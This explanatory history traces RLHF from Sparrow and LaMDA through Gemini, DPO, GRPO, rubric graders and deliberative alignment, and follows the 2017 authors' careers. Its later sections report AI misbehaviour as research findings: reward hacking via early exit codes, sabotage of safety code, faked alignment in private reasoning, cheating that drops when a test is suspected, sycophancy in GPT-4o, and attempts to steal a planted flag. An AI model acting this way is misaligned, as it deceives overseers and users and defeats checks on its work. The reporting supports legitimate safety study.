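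Anthropic had let its workers decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, whereas Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow. For example, it should not offer financial advice, make threats, pretend to have a body or repeat itself unnecessarily. The raters were all native English speakers in the United Kingdom with a degree, and they had two tasks.

In one task, participants read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several continuations, usually four. The team collected about 50,000 comparisons this way and added 23,412 from GopherCite. In the other task, adversarial probing, a participant received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then reported whether it had. The team collected 14,576 of these conversations.

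To test whether specific rules were useful, the researchers gave half of the participants in one experiment a single general rule against harmful statements. Participants who had one specific rule were better at provoking violations of it, especially when few people would think of the rule, such as the one on financial advice. Raters also agreed more often about whether a conversation broke a specific rule than about whether it was harmful in general. Their agreement was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for general harm, on a standard scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The general rule was still useful, because at least 19 of 566 conversations that probed it contained harms that no specific rule covered.

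Sparrow had separate reward models for the two kinds of judgement. A preference model scored replies as in earlier work. A rule model took the conversation and the text of one rule as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had followed that rule, so a single network could handle all the rules. During reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward was its preference score plus the average of its rule scores, minus small penalties for length and a large one for bad formatting. Sparrow also generated the user's side of many practice conversations, and another language model supplied hostile questions.

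When Sparrow was in use, it wrote eight candidate replies and showed the one with the highest combined score:

score = exp(R) / (exp(R) + exp(R_avg)) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

R is the reply's preference score, R_avg is the average preference score, and each p is the probability that the reply follows a given one of the n rules. The first part is the 2017 formula, comparing the reply with an average one. The second part is the geometric mean of these n probabilities.

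Suppose a reply scores one point above the average, so the first part is 0.73. It is certain to follow 22 of the rules but has a 1 per cent chance of following the last one. The second part is 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82, and the combined score is 0.60. An average reply that is certain to follow every rule scores 0.50. The formula ranks the first reply higher even though it almost certainly breaks a rule, so Sparrow's rules were factors to weigh against popularity, not prohibitions.

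The rules still had a large effect. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations, and raters preferred its replies to those of models that had only a prompt or supervised training. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters judged the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78 per cent of the time. Training on the preference score alone made raters like the replies more but increased rule violations. Anthropic had found the same conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

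Sparrow did not improve on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical and legal advice. The team had collected less data on some of these to protect the raters' well-being, and web searches often returned pages that supported the bad answer. On ambiguous questions designed to reveal social bias, training also raised Sparrow's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no lean and 1 means always choosing the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow saying less often that it did not know. A rule about individual replies can hardly catch this bias, because it shows only across many replies.

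### Google's other assistant

Google had been developing its own chatbot separately from DeepMind. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a model with 137 billion parameters that learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning. The paper's dozens of co-authors included Noam Shazeer and Quoc Le of Google Brain, but none of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper.

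The raters answered questions about single replies and compared nothing. Five people judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and a majority decided. Others checked replies from 8,000 conversations against a list of safety objectives. LaMDA then learned to predict these ratings as well as to write replies. It wrote several candidates, discarded any whose predicted safety was too low, and ranked the rest by this sum:

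score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

LaMDA scored each candidate reply by tripling the probability that it was sensible, then adding the probabilities that it was specific and interesting. A reply with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 3.4 and loses to one with 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, which scores 3.7. LaMDA also removed replies that fell below a safety threshold, so a high score could not make up for poor safety, whereas in Sparrow's formula it could.

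These learned filters do the same job as a reward model, but Thoppilan and colleagues used them to choose among finished replies and to clean up training data. They ran 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue through the filters, kept the best 800,000, and trained LaMDA to imitate those. Human ratings therefore shaped the model only through the choice of training examples.

The team also trained LaMDA to use a search tool. In 4,000 further conversations, workers researched its factual claims with the tool and rewrote its replies, and LaMDA learned to imitate both the searches and the corrections. In the final tests, raters found 92.3 per cent of its replies sensible and could trace 73.2 per cent of the replies with factual claims to a known source. Glaese and colleagues noted that LaMDA's safety objectives were similar to Sparrow's rules, but that it used "supervised learning and ranking rather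 than reinforcement learning".

### From Bard to Gemini

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, using a version of LaMDA, a model trained without reinforcement learning. In April, Google announced it would merge Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Bard moved to a newer model, PaLM 2, in May. The first Gemini models followed in December, and Google later renamed Bard after them.

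The technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google's team post-trained its models. The team first collected prompts typical of real use. It then trained the models to imitate good answers written by experts or by a model, with people sometimes revising the model's answers. Next, raters compared candidate answers and gave feedback on individual ones, and the team used this data to train reward models "to output rewards that align with human preferences as closely as possible". Finally, it used reinforcement learning to train Gemini against those reward models.

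Two of the team's remarks resemble ideas from the 2017 project, though neither is specific enough to identify a source. The team wrote that for many abilities people find it easier to say which answer is better than to demonstrate an ideal one. They also described a loop in which "RL continually pushes the boundaries of the RM", or reward model, while new data and evaluation keep improving it.

*Gemini* reports that RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning alone, and gives one measurement of the gain. Raters compared two versions of a Gemini model on questions about images and favored the one with RLHF by 0.22 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The description of the training method doesn't give the number of comparisons or the size of the reward models. It also doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm, so readers cannot tell whether Google DeepMind kept A2C, which GopherCite and Sparrow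 had used, or switched to PPO like OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Did Gemini inherit DeepMind's version?

There is evidence that Gemini inherited the method from DeepMind's earlier work. DeepMind had trained GopherCite and Sparrow with human comparisons, reward models and reinforcement learning before ChatGPT was released, so the merged laboratory did not need to learn the technique from a competitor. Two of its leaders, Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, came from DeepMind and had co-written the Sparrow paper. Some working practices also match. Gemini's raters judged single answers as well as comparing answers, as GopherCite's and Sparrow's had, and the Sparrow and Gemini teams both required a living wage for the people who supplied the data.

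The Gemini team cited neither GopherCite nor Sparrow in its description of post-training. It cited Anthropic's April 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant for RLHF, InstructGPT among others for supervised fine-tuning, and LaMDA and Constitutional AI on balancing several objectives. Sparrow does appear in the safety evaluations, as the source of a set-up for testing bias. The omission seems more significant because the team credited other in-house work. It called DeepMind's image model Flamingo part of "our own foundational work", and it used the Chinchilla paper's method to decide how much text to train on. Otherwise the omission would mean little, since researchers often cite whichever paper is best known.

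The safety training also looks more like Anthropic's than Sparrow's. *Gemini* describes about 20 types of harm, which the team drew from its safety policies for Gemini models rather than from Sparrow's 23 rules, and used to generate harmful requests. The team added its safety comparisons to the general reward-model data, as Anthropic had done, and mentioned no separate rule model. To produce examples of safe answers, it used a recipe "loosely inspired" by Constitutional AI, with versions of Google's policies as the constitution.

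Google may have adopted RLHF because of ChatGPT. The timing fits, since LaMDA had no reinforcement learning in January 2022, ChatGPT came out that November, and Gemini had RLHF in December 2023. The Gemini team cited the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's April 2022 paper, but both were several months older than ChatGPT, so the citations don't show whether Google made the decision before or after ChatGPT's release. Bard's training might settle the question, because Bard was the product under pressure between the releases of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Gemini team compared its models with a version of Bard that had "an older post-training recipe", but did not describe the recipe or say whether it included reinforcement learning.

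RLHF probably reached Gemini through a combination of influences. DeepMind supplied people who knew how to run it on large language models, OpenAI and Anthropic had published recipes for general assistants, and ChatGPT gave Google a commercial reason to hurry. The technical papers show that the expertise and the recipes were available, but not who chose Gemini's method, when they chose it, or whose code the team started from.

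Whether the Gemini team learned RLHF from colleagues or from competitors, a good part of what it learned came from the 2017 authors. GopherCite explicitly followed the 2017 paper. Sparrow does not cite that paper, but it extended GopherCite's training set-up and took the form of its preference model from OpenAI's 2019 paper, which Amodei, Brown and Christiano had co-written. InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant also built on OpenAI's earlier work.

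## How much of the 2017 method survives in post-training today?

The Gemini team's December 2023 recipe still had all five main parts of the 2017 method: human judges, comparisons, a learned reward model, reinforcement learning against it, and feedback gathered during training. Since then the labs have relied more on reinforcement learning but have found other sources for the reward. Programs that check answers, or language models that grade them, can now do much of the judging that contractors did for the Atari agents.

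In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to respond to instructions. Preference fine-tuning, which RLHF dominates, mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves the model at tasks with checkable answers. Lambert calls RLHF "now just one piece of post-training", but adds that developers who want the best models cannot easily do without it.

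### What the labs disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason before they answer, and lists grading during reinforcement learning among the places where it improved Astra's alignment. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, OpenAI and its vendors created some of the training data, in part with experienced professionals, and earlier GPT models generated other data. The summary does not mention people comparing answers, but the European form has no question about comparisons, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them.

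OpenAI was more open in May 2025, when it had to explain a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It said that it first trained a model to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whereas the 2017 method used a single learned reward. The signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users liked it.

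According to the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, after pretraining the company trains the model on written material about Claude, then on examples of an AI behaving well, and then with "reinforcement learning of various kinds". When it released the constitution, Anthropic said that Claude itself uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 still listed human feedback among the training techniques, alongside Constitutional AI. A November 2025 study of reward hacking by Anthropic researchers also used RLHF as safety training.

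Google states most plainly that it still uses human preferences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists instruction-tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data among the model's post-training data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) confirms that later models in that family build on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 4 Argon, listed in the index of Google DeepMind's *Model cards* with a date of October 2026, belongs to a newer family. How Google collects its data is less clear. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scores the company 0 for explaining how it acquires data.

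| Part of the 2017 method | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | User ratings for GPT-4o (2025); no mention in the GPT-6 Astra data summary | Human feedback for Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Human-preference data for Gemini 3 Pro (2025); collection method not disclosed |
| Comparisons | No mention in the GPT-6 Astra data summary | Rankings made by Claude (2026) | Form of the preference data not disclosed |
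| Learned reward model | Several reward signals for GPT-4o (2025) | Implied by the use of RLHF in the 2025 study | Used for the first Gemini models (2023); not disclosed for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, for GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Yes (2026) | Yes, for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) |
| Feedback gathered during training | Grading during reinforcement learning (2026); role of people not specified | New human comparisons about once a week in 2022; no schedule in the 2026 constitution | Described for the first Gemini models (2023); not disclosed for Gemini 3 Pro |

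Reinforcement learning is the only part of the method with a clear "yes" in the table for all three labs, and the 2017 team took it ready-made from other people's work. The table probably understates how much else survives, because the labs now publish far less detail than they used to. The InstructGPT paper lists the number of prompts for each training step, but readers cannot work out from the newer documents how many human comparisons a current model learned from, or whether those comparisons made much difference.

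### Comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, keeps the human comparisons but drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which also appears in OpenAI's 2019 paper and makes each text's probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). Solving this for the reward r gives

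r = β × log(π / π₀) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

Any policy π therefore has an implied reward for each answer, which depends on how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. The constant is very hard to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and the constant is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels out. The training loss is then

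loss = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)), with r = β × log(π / π₀)

This is the loss Anthropic used for its preference models in 2021, except that the scores now come from the policy's own probabilities, so reducing the loss changes the policy directly.

At the start of training, π equals π₀ for every answer, so both rewards are 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and some training makes the preferred answer 148 times as likely as before and the rejected one 1/148 as likely. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5. The policy now implies a 73 per cent chance that a person would pick the preferred answer, and the loss has fallen to 0.31.

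Rafailov and his co-authors tested DPO on OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, among other tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the reference summaries about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. The difference is small and the judge was a language model, but DPO was also much simpler to run.

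DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF trains a policy on answers it has just generated. Training on a fixed set of comparisons failed for the Atari agents, but it does less harm to pretrained models. Developers can also generate new pairs from the latest policy and train again. Meta used DPO for its Llama 3 models in 2024, and OpenAI has offered it to developers who want to adapt its models. Neither fact shows that GPT-6, Claude or Gemini depends on DPO.

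### Rewards for correct answers

A larger change came with verifiable rewards, which need no preferences. The policy solves a mathematics problem and a program compares the result with a known answer, or it writes code and the program runs tests on it. Lambert and other researchers at the Allen Institute for AI popularised the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in their 2024 paper on Tülu 3, an open model with a published recipe. They used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning of this kind. A language model made many of the comparisons for the DPO stage.

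The best-known published example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In one experiment, DeepSeek's researchers applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without any supervised fine-tuning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the response was in the right format. First-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The researchers avoided a learned reward model here because they had found that the policy might exploit such a model's errors in a long training run. They later used learned reward models of human preferences when they trained the finished R1 on general questions.

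DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO normally trains a second network to estimate how much reward the policy should expect, and then favours answers that beat the estimate. GRPO saves the cost of that network. It has the policy write several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate:

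advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the policy is asked how many prime numbers lie between 10 and 30, and its four answers are 6, 5, 7 and 5. The right answer is 6, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in an answer, including any reasoning the model wrote first, gets that answer's advantage.

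Later in training, the policy might get three of the four right. Each correct answer then has an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need questions that the policy can solve sometimes but not always.

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, but for a different purpose than in the 2017 project. The 2017 team used comparisons to find out what people wanted. GRPO already has a reward for each answer and uses the comparison only to set the size of the adjustment. The algorithm also works with any source of reward, and *DeepSeekMath* itself used a learned reward model.

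Training on checkable results is much older than the 2017 paper. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM trained TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, by having it play against itself and basing its reward on the outcome of each game. In 2015, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to text, using automatic scores that count the words a sentence shares with a reference. An agent rewarded for passing unit tests is more like the 2017 team's benchmark agents, which learned from the true score, than the agents that learned from human choices.

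Training with verifiable rewards did take some of its methods from RLHF, but little from the 2017 paper itself. *DeepSeekMath* started from a supervised fine-tuned model, used an algorithm derived from PPO, and applied a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model. OpenAI's language work had made that combination familiar, but neither PPO nor the KL penalty came from the 2017 project.

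### Graders with a marking scheme

Most requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, a developer can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer to a particular prompt should do, and have a language model score answers against it. A model or program that scores answers is often called a grader. Lambert treats rubrics as AI feedback written for a specific prompt.

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, shows how the marking works. Doctors wrote criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations and assigned each criterion positive or negative points. Suppose a user describes an hour of chest pain spreading down one arm. A rubric might award 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for explaining why, and deduct 8 for suggesting they wait until morning. The grader decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided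 by the most an answer could earn. An answer that recommends an ambulance without explaining why scores 10/15, or 0.67.

HealthBench is a test, but developers can also use the same kind of score as a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI did so in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), training a small model with GRPO on medical questions. It did better than a model trained on a single overall rating from a language model.

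People still shape this reward by deciding what belongs in the rubric or building the model that writes it. They now express their judgement as written criteria before the policy answers, whereas the 2017 judges reacted to behaviour they had seen. Written criteria make the standard easier to inspect and change. But the doctors have to put into words everything they would recognise in a good answer, a difficulty the 2017 method was meant to avoid.

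Rubrics can favour long answers because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore corrects its HealthBench results for length. On the harder professional version, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.5 wrote 3,818 characters on average, so its score fell from 57.2 to 51.8. OpenAI's 2020 reward model for summaries also favoured length, but it learned that bias from examples.

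Google DeepMind has also moved towards using models as judges. For its Gemini 2.5 models, released in 2025, it used more computing power for reinforcement learning than before and combined verifiable rewards with model-generated ones. Those judge models had presumably been post-trained too, quite possibly with human comparisons, so some human preferences may reach the new model indirectly, though nobody outside the labs can measure how much.

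### Training on written principles

When OpenAI first published its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, in May 2024, it intended it as guidance for researchers and for the people who provide human feedback. It also said it would explore whether models could learn from the document directly. By December it had a method for doing so with its safety rules, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues described in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024):

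1. A model receives a request along with the relevant safety rules. It reasons about how the rules apply and then answers.
2. A second model, which can also read the rules, scores the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI keeps the good examples.
3. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts and trains a model to imitate the reasoning and the answers. The model has to recall the rules for itself.
4. The model practises with reinforcement learning, and the judge that knows the rules supplies the reward. At this stage the judge does not see the reasoning, because the researchers did not want to teach the model to hide bad intentions in it.

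No step requires a person to label answers. The third step resembles the context distillation that Anthropic used in 2021 to make a model behave as if it had read a long prompt. The fourth keeps the basic arrangement of 2017, in which a policy is trained against a judge prepared in advance, but this judge is given written instructions instead of having to learn them from thousands of human choices.

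OpenAI says it teaches GPT-6 Astra the Model Spec through many varied examples of how the principles apply in practice, so that the model develops judgement that carries over to new situations. Anthropic has a similar aim. The original Constitutional AI used short principles, but Anthropic's 2026 constitution is a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. The clearest remnant of the 2017 comparisons at Anthropic is the ranking of answers based on that document, though Claude now does the ranking instead of people.

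A model trained on a principle does not necessarily follow it. Under the constitution, Claude is meant to behave consistently "whether or not you think you’re being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

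According to the post, this is tentative work done in a couple of days. The figures come from a single environment. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs, a third of the rate of the next most honest model. Even so, the single-environment result suggests that some of its restraint depended on what it believed about the situation.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The weaknesses of the 2017 method reappeared publicly in April 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April, and users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them regardless of merit. Some posted conversations in which it applauded a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

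In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the company's own diagnosis, and it did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the buttons.

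If the diagnosis is right, this failure is the same kind as the robot hand's in 2017, because people's approval was a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted. The 2017 team could give its judges a better view, but a user asking for advice often has no better way to judge it, and may simply enjoy being praised.

The checks before the release failed in a similar way. The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and it released the update based on the positive results despite the testers' concerns. It later said this was the wrong decision and that it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch.

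OpenAI's data summary for GPT-6 Astra says the company may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. The summary doesn't distinguish between the text of those conversations and any ratings that users gave.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Anthropic researchers MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied a failure of verifiable rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, mainly by training it on documents that described them. One trick was to end a Python program early with an exit code that the testing software treated as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude models, choosing ones they knew to be vulnerable to cheating.

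The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, in 12 per cent of cases it tried to sabotage the work in a way that would have made cheating harder to detect. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half the time its private reasoning showed that it was pretending to be better behaved than it was.

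They then applied ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards the model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in many agentic tasks. This gap in the policy resembles the problem with the 2017 reward model, which went wrong in situations its comparisons had not covered. More varied safety training worked better.

An odder remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought the model had stopped associating cheating with being a bad actor in general. Anthropic has since used a version of this technique to train Claude.

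The experiment shows that a real training task can reward cheating and that the effects can spread, but not how often this happens in normal training, because it was set up to produce cheating. In the coding tasks, the policy passed tests written by engineers without solving the problem, so no learned reward model was at fault. The result was much like the circling boat in CoastRunners. Verifiable rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but they bring back the hand-written reward that the 2017 project set out to replace.

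An answer key can also be wrong. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026), a forum post, gives a second-hand account of Claude Fable 5.2 in a training environment where it knew the published answer was incorrect. It expected the answer key to reward that answer anyway, and reasoned that an honest reply would score worse. A person comparing the two replies might have caught the mistake if they knew the subject well enough.

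Developers can reduce cheating by penalising it, and OpenAI reports doing so for GPT-6 Astra. To test the result, OpenAI gave models some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag, and planted a second flag in the software that ran the test. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attempt to steal the second flag in 55.4 per cent of cases. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the problems honestly. The result is encouraging because OpenAI had not trained Astra on this trap, but OpenAI warned that two planted targets in one kind of task are weak evidence of how it would behave in other situations.

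Patel (2026) paraphrases Christiano's view of such repairs in *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a November 2026 podcast interview. Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The hope, as Patel summarises it, is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving their successors.

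## Where did the six authors go, and did the method travel with them?

In June 2017 the six authors worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. By late 2026 three of them, Amodei, Brown and Leike, were at Anthropic, which was founded after they wrote the paper. Legg was still at DeepMind, and Christiano had returned to OpenAI to help oversee it.

| Author | June 2017 | Moves since | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
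| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Left early 2021; founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021; US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 | Executive director of ARC (August 2026); OpenAI Foundation board (September 2026); government adviser |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI, early 2021 to May 2024 | Anthropic, since May 2024 |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | Chief executive of Anthropic |
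| Tom Brown | OpenAI | Google Brain by December 2017; OpenAI again; co-founded Anthropic in 2021 | Runs Anthropic's computing infrastructure |
| Shane Legg | DeepMind | None | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Miljan Martic | DeepMind | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Amodei's position is the easiest to confirm. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, a June report on the company's plans to go public, describes him as co-founder and chief executive. Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart last updated in May 2026, dates all seven co-founders' departure from OpenAI to 2020, while NeuronFeed's directory entry *Tom Brown* dates it to 2021. The entry also lists Brown as head of the computing infrastructure team, and Komo, another directory, lists him as Chief Compute Officer. Directories are weak evidence for a title, but these two agree on what he does.

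Leike's exact role is less clear, because Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls Evan Hubinger Anthropic's alignment science lead.

Christiano has moved furthest from training models. He left OpenAI to return to theory and then founded ARC, a nonprofit that also set up a team to test AI models for dangerous abilities. That team became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as head of AI safety. He remains a senior technical adviser there, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Since he had worked on evaluating models at CAISI, that probably leaves him a much smaller job.

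### Irving, Lowe and Schulman

Geoffrey Irving arguably carried RLHF further than most of the six authors did. He joined OpenAI in mid-2017, started its language-model team in 2018, and had moved to DeepMind by the time OpenAI published its 2020 paper on summaries. At DeepMind he worked on GopherCite and Sparrow, the lab's first language systems trained with RLHF. He later went to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

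Ryan Lowe applied the method to products without changing employer. According to Christiano, the InstructGPT work that Lowe led began inside Christiano's team and then split off into a separate team.

John Schulman led the development of PPO and helped build ChatGPT. He joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left about six months later.

Amodei and Brown were the only Anthropic founders among the eight people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 language paper, and Amodei was the only one among the nine who wrote the 2020 paper. The founders therefore included the manager of the early RLHF work and one of its engineers, but not Ziegler or Stiennon, the papers' first authors.

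### Arrivals compared with first uses

Anyone who brought the method to a laboratory must have arrived before the laboratory began using it. The dates below are for the first published use of RLHF on language models.

| Laboratory | First published use | Already there, or arrived earlier | Arrived later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2019 | Christiano, Amodei, Brown, Irving | Leike (2021) |
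| DeepMind | March 2022 | Legg, Irving; Leike until early 2021 | None of those named here |
| Anthropic | April 2022 | Amodei, Brown | Leike (2024), Schulman (2024) |

Leike did not introduce RLHF at either OpenAI or Anthropic, though he had spent four years at DeepMind on RLHF and related work. By the time he joined OpenAI, it had published two papers on RLHF for language and was already working on applying the method to products. Anthropic had been publishing on RLHF for two years when he arrived.

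When Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, Jan Leike, his co-author from DeepMind on the 2017 paper, took over his team. Their earlier work together probably helped bring Leike to OpenAI, though neither man mentions it in his account of the move.

The departures from OpenAI are better evidence than Leike's arrival of whether the method depended on particular people. By early 2021 Christiano, Amodei, Brown and Irving, half the 2019 paper's author list, had all left. OpenAI still published InstructGPT about a year later and released ChatGPT before the end of 2022. Enough other people had learned how to do the work, including Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Lowe, and the company still had the infrastructure that Irving's team had built.

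The dates fit with Anthropic's founders bringing the method with them when they left OpenAI in 2020. Their first paper on assistants, at the end of 2021, already described training preference models, and they added reinforcement learning the following April. They had deliberately tried simpler methods first, so the delay doesn't suggest that they had to learn the technique from others.

A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post argued that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and that Anthropic should not count as a separate case because it was "in substantial parts the same employees". The point about Anthropic is fair for 2022, but the broader claim overlooks DeepMind, which had published GopherCite and Sparrow by then. Still, DeepMind hardly arrived at the method independently, since Irving worked on both systems.

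Shared employees also explain less about Anthropic today. The company grew from roughly 300 people in December 2023 to around 3,000 by May 2026, according to Palazzolo, so most of its staff joined long after its founders had settled on RLHF.

DeepMind is the hardest case to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg had used the method there on Atari games since 2017, but DeepMind had not applied it to language. Irving is the obvious person to have brought that work, because he had just run the first such project at OpenAI. But DeepMind also needed a language model good enough to train this way, as OpenAI's failed 2017 prototype had shown, and Gopher was more capable than any model it had before. Irving's arrival and the growth of DeepMind's models could each explain the timing of its RLHF work on language, and both may well have been necessary.

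### Know-how

A newcomer could learn the method without hiring one of the six, because the 2017 paper was public and OpenAI also published its comparisons of summaries and the code for its early experiments. The clearest example is PPO. Schulman and his colleagues had described it in a paper, so Anthropic was already using it by April 2022, more than two years before he joined.

A paper leaves out much of what its authors learned through trial and error. A normalisation problem held up Matthew Rahtz's reproduction of the 2017 method for months, and someone from the original team might have spotted it in a day. Christiano counts this kind of experience among the main benefits of having built RLHF. He thinks that implementing one idea teaches people skills they can use on later proposals, even quite different ones, and that most implementation difficulties get easier with practice.

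It's harder to show that such experience reached Anthropic. The company's April 2022 paper used the training setup from OpenAI's 2020 paper, which the team could have adopted without any former OpenAI staff. The team also did not use the detailed labeller instructions that OpenAI had introduced after its disappointing summaries in 2019, although Amodei had co-written the 2019 and 2020 OpenAI papers and Anthropic's. Either he did not bring this lesson to Anthropic, or the team knew it and decided that a larger and more varied dataset mattered more.

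### What the authors wanted to work on next

Leike's priorities are easier to follow from one employer to the next because he has given interviews throughout. At DeepMind he worked on RLHF and on recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants, themselves trained with reward models, help people judge harder work. By 2023 he was head of alignment at OpenAI and told Wiblin that "we fundamentally don't think that RLHF will scale". RLHF relies on people being able to tell which of two responses is better, and Leike expected this to stop being true as AI systems took on harder tasks.

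He gave the example of a system that writes a large, complicated program. No reviewer could find all the bugs unaided, but if an AI assistant points to a line and explains what is wrong with it, the reviewer only has to check the explanation, which is much easier. Developers could train the assistant with RLHF and then use it to help people judge the program-writing system. This is meant to reduce a flaw that Leike pointed out in RLHF. RLHF trains a system to avoid mistakes that humans would find, whereas developers want it to avoid all mistakes, or at least those it recognises itself.

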